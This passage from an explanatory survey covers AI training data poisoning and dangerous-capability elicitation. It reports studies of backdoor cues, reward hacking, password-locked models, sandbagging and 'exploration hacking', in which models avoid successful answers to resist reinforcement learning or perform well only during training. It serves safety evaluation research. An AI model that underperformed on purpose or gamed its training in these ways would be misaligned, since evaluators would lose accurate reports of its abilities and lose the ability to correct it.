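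Another of their experiments shows that the cue can be an ordinary topic. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, and its score on a truthfulness test matched the original model's. But when they asked about boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. A safety tester who didn't know about the fish recipes would be unlikely to include these questions.

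The third repair, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that requests the behaviour or makes it acceptable. This is meant to keep the model from learning the behaviour as part of its own character. It prevented misalignment on standard questions, but the instruction became a cue for misalignment, as did harmless instructions of a similar form and even some with the opposite meaning. The cues had a weaker effect, but still some, when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included reasoning. Both features are typical of reinforcement learning, which gives some reason to expect milder effects there.

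Dubiński and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. In Anthropic's reward hacking experiments, however, a model that was later trained on human feedback then behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved in other contexts. Clean data can even strengthen a behavior's link to a cue, as it did in Clarke's diluted datasets.

### Cases outside research

None of these studies documents a real attacker poisoning the reinforcement learning of a deployed model. Researchers ran the demonstrations on their own models or with test accounts. The closest real event they mention was an accident. In April 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. Hillel and colleagues cite this as a warning about learning from user feedback.

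The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. A successful backdoor would leave the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, and few people outside the developer can inspect the training data or compare successive versions of the weights.

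## Using small training runs to find out what a model can do

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The simplest test scores the model's answers to questions. If a few training examples can bring out an ability, this test understates what a user with modest resources could get the model to do, because anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, and developers should also test fine-tuned versions before publishing weights.

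Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, are expected to match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse a model. The code lists fine-tuning among the methods. Developers who keep their weights private can also learn from fine-tuning their models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that fine-tuning attacks tended to succeed at least as often as attacks through prompts alone.

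A second worry is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. An evaluator cannot easily tell from a low score whether the model is sandbagging or lacks the ability. Researchers therefore plant a known ability in a model, hide it, and check which methods recover it.

### Abilities locked behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes capable models trained on good answers when the prompt contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers when it did not. The score with the password gives the true ability, and an elicitation method succeeds if it reaches that score without the password.

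Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks that need long answers, supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest that a full solution is harder to memorize and more informative than a letter, which can supply at most two bits of information when there are four choices.

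When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed that model but stayed below their true ability, however many demonstrations they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation Anthropic published in 2024, which tried to bring out Claude 3's dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Unlocking usually spread across subjects. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on one locked task could unlock another, even when the two had different passwords. Demonstrations from a subject the researchers had never locked were much less effective.

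Fine-tuning may undo these locks easily because fine-tuning created them. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch with the lock already in the data. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, but still only a small number.

### Rewards without demonstrations

People can't demonstrate a task that exceeds human skill, but they may still be able to check the result. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with several methods, including expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model wrote 640 answers and trained on the best 64, so a full run needed 32,000 graded answers.

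Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that seldom produced correct answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. They warn that real hidden abilities may be harder to recover, because their weak models had been trained to attempt the tasks, which gave reinforcement learning some attempts to reward.

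### How the methods compare

*The Elicitation Game* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to a summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026). On programming, only fine-tuning worked, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports.

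Later results complicate this ranking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared methods on two versions of a Mistral model, each locked once with a password and once by "circuit-breaking", which trains the model in a way that disrupts its internal activity instead of teaching it to imitate a weaker model. The table gives the accuracy each method recovered.

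| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, Instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
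| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Worked examples did well on the password-locked models and badly on the circuit-broken ones. Fine-tuning did worse than a good prompt on the password-locked models, and its results varied widely across five runs. An evaluator who tried only one of the first four methods would have badly underestimated at least one of these models.

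The last row shows one of a newer family of methods that change a model's internal workings directly. *Reference-Grafting* describes another method of this kind, which did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On models released with *The Elicitation Game*, that method closed 99% and 94% of the gap for two Mistral models but only 44% for a Gemma model.

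### An exercise with two teams

Evaluators of a real model do not know whether it can do more than its test results show. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless given a password. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming. It classified one of the five correctly using prompts, transcripts and measurements of internal activity, and two of the five when it could also train the models.

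Training still recovered the hidden abilities very well. For each test, the second team took one correct solution written by a stronger model, fine-tuned the sandbagging model on it for many passes, and kept the version that scored highest. This restored one of the sandbagging models to full performance on every test. The team ran out of time to try it on the other model's hidden task, but a later check showed it would have worked there too.

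Honest models also improved, which made them harder to identify. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the team wrongly continued to suspect it. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves they had seen, and their higher scores don't show general skill at the game.

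Even when a model is sandbagging, training can raise its score by more than it was hiding. One model improved by about 35 points on hacking challenges after training on one demonstration, although giving it its password raised its score by only 13. Choosing the best-scoring version also inflates such figures somewhat. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend training on the test task itself.

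Training on a different task is less reliable. One of the two sandbagging models underperformed on many tests, and a demonstration from one test usually restored its performance on others. The other model underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and demonstrations from other tests did not help. Training against refusals did not restore either model's performance, though it had worked in earlier experiments.

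These models had only learned when to perform badly. Taylor and colleagues caution that it could be harder to get full performance from a model that reasons about its own goals, since it might adapt to the training. Their two sandbagging models also came from the same Llama model.

### Models that avoid exploring

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so a model could resist training by avoiding approaches that would succeed. Jang and colleagues call it exploration hacking when a model changes what it tries in order to influence the result of training.

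Researchers trained models to underperform in certain contexts, then tried to recover the ability with reinforcement learning (GRPO). In a programming experiment, the normal model passed about 65% of tests and the underperforming one about 20%. Reinforcement learning doubled or tripled the score of a version that was lightly trained to underperform. A more thoroughly trained version barely improved, yet it kept its full ability in contexts that did not trigger underperformance.

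Supervised fine-tuning overcame this resistance. About 100 steps of training on good solutions from a much smaller model restored the full programming ability. In a biology experiment, ten steps using a set of 2,560 demonstrations were enough. Jang and colleagues treat supervised fine-tuning as a basic check because an evaluator may have no good demonstrations of the ability being tested.

Some frontier models also reasoned explicitly about holding back their exploration when they knew enough about their training. This is evidence that they can think of the strategy, but nobody trained them to resist, and the experiment did not test whether they could sustain it during a real training run.

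*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at the same conference in 2026, studied how to train a sandbagging model when the only available supervisors are weaker than the model. Training the model to imitate a weak supervisor's solutions broke its habit of underperforming, and reinforcement learning then recovered its full ability. With reinforcement learning alone, the model almost always exploited errors in the grading. Imitation alone was enough only when the supervisor was not much weaker than the model.

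The method worked only when the model could not tell training from ordinary use. Otherwise, it could perform well during training and resume sandbagging afterwards. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* adds that the tasks were short and the planted behaviour may have been superficial. Long projects offer many more chances for subtle mistakes.

### When a small run limits the risk

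A successful run shows that a model can do a task after that much training. It does not show that the model was hiding the ability, or even that it had the ability before the run. Someone assessing misuse can often ignore whether the run revealed the ability or created it, since a user who did the same training would get it too.

A failed run is much harder to interpret. The example may have been poor, the useful behaviour may never have appeared in the samples, or the model may have withheld it. Drawing more samples cannot rule out the last possibility, because the model could withhold the behaviour every time.

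*Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains when a model's failure is evidence of a limit on its ability. A model fine-tuned on good demonstrations should perform at least as well as the demonstrations or as well as it is able to imitate them, whichever is lower. If a model still plays chess worse than grandmasters after training on their games, it was probably below grandmaster level before. If it matches them, it may have been far better than they are, and training on their games could not have revealed this.

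The inference therefore depends on several conditions:

- The demonstrations are at least as good as the level of ability that would be dangerous.
- They cover roughly the same tasks as the test and the expected use.
- The model can do the task in the way they show. A model might fail to copy a human hacker and still succeed with a method of its own.
- The model does not treat training as a special occasion.

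Training with rewards alone offers no comparable guarantee. Redwood Research expects exploration hacking to be easiest for a model that can already identify the successful action and clearly distinguish it from the rest. For instance, a model that has information about a secret software flaw can leave it out of every answer. Avoiding success is harder when the model can't predict what will succeed, or when good answers resemble bad ones and random variation produces some good ones by accident. Redwood Research is very uncertain about how hard the problem will be overall.

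A control makes a failure more informative. The evaluator can apply the same procedure to a similar model with a planted ability, as Jang and colleagues did with models that had not learned to resist. If the procedure also fails on the control, the evaluator can't conclude anything from it about the model under test. If it works on the control, a broken set-up is a less likely explanation for the first failure, though the suspect model may still resist better than the control.

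### Three abilities with the same score

Suppose a model scores 10% on each of three dangerous tasks when an evaluator only prompts it. The figures below are invented to show how much the risks could differ.

| Task | Prompting only | One example | 5,000 examples | Easier tasks first, then the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| B | 10% | 11% | 70% | 71% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |

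Training on one example is enough to raise the model's score on task A to 70%, so the evaluator should treat 70% as the model's score for anyone able to fine-tune it. Results such as those in *Bits That Count* and *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* make such a jump unsurprising. The evaluator should repeat the test on problems that the model cannot solve by copying the example, which would have exposed the tic-tac-toe result. The evaluator should also try training on an example that teaches only the answer format. If that accounts for most of the gain, a better prompt might produce it without training, and the ability would be even easier to obtain than the run suggests.

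**The task needs thousands of examples.** A one-example test of task B would fail, and the evaluator could conclude only that this example, used in this way, was not enough. Larger runs show that the ability can be elicited with more examples. How much protection this requirement gives depends on where the examples come from. Expert laboratory reports, for instance, can't be downloaded for free by the thousand as school exercises can.

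The amount of training needed to bring out a capability can also fall suddenly. Rahman and colleagues, for example, made Llama able to learn from eight problems by first fine-tuning it on thousands of solutions with full reasoning. If someone publishes a model prepared this way, later users need only the eight problems. An evaluator who expects others to share their work should therefore estimate both the total training needed and the amount left to do once a prepared model is available.

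**A curriculum is needed.** Task C is the easiest to misjudge, since adding more problems of the same difficulty does not help. As in Prakash and Buvanesh's maze experiment, a flat reward curve shows only that direct training failed to start. The evaluator should try problems at several levels of difficulty before concluding anything about the ability.

A model that was withholding the ability would produce the same flat curve, and demonstrations can help distinguish withholding from a lack of ability. If a handful of good solutions to the target task raises the score sharply, the model already had the ability or was close to it. If the score rises only after a long sequence of lessons, the training may have created the ability. Redwood Research notes that countermeasures against exploration hacking can also teach a model things it did not know. If training did create the ability, the 70%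 figure would overstate what users can get from the released model by prompting alone, but it would still describe what a determined user with the weights could build.

### Reporting the cost beside the score

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) stated the cost of drawing out the capabilities of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model by describing the adversary they assumed. This adversary had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to do as well as it could on biology and cybersecurity tests, and it still scored below OpenAI's o3 overall, which helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss. Other open-weight models scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most biology tests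 without the same training, so with that training they may score higher than the comparison suggests.

A budget like this gives the result a clear meaning, but a single large run does not show whether $100 would have achieved nearly as much. Evaluators could instead report the best score at several levels of effort, from prompting alone, through one and then a hundred demonstrations, to the largest run they can afford. For each level, they could list:

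- the number of distinct examples, and who or what wrote the solutions
- the number of answers the model generated and someone had to grade
- the computing cost and the staff time, including runs that failed
- the result of the same procedure on a control model

The number of examples alone understates the work involved. Greenblatt's expert iteration used no demonstrations but required 32,000 graded answers, and Wang's longest one-problem runs generated far more. Wang and colleagues had also trained on their full problem set to rank the candidate problems. Most of the problems they tried worked well, so someone using their method could probably skip the ranking, but where only a rare example works, finding it may take most of the effort.

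An estimate of the resources needed to elicit a capability should also include expertise. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their training data took more skill than a novice is likely to have. Developers already publish some of this information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclose about their methods, including how much computing they allow a model during a test.

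The estimate should also include a date, because published weights stay available while training methods, datasets and demonstrations from stronger models keep improving. An ability that cost a million dollars to elicit at release may later cost very little.
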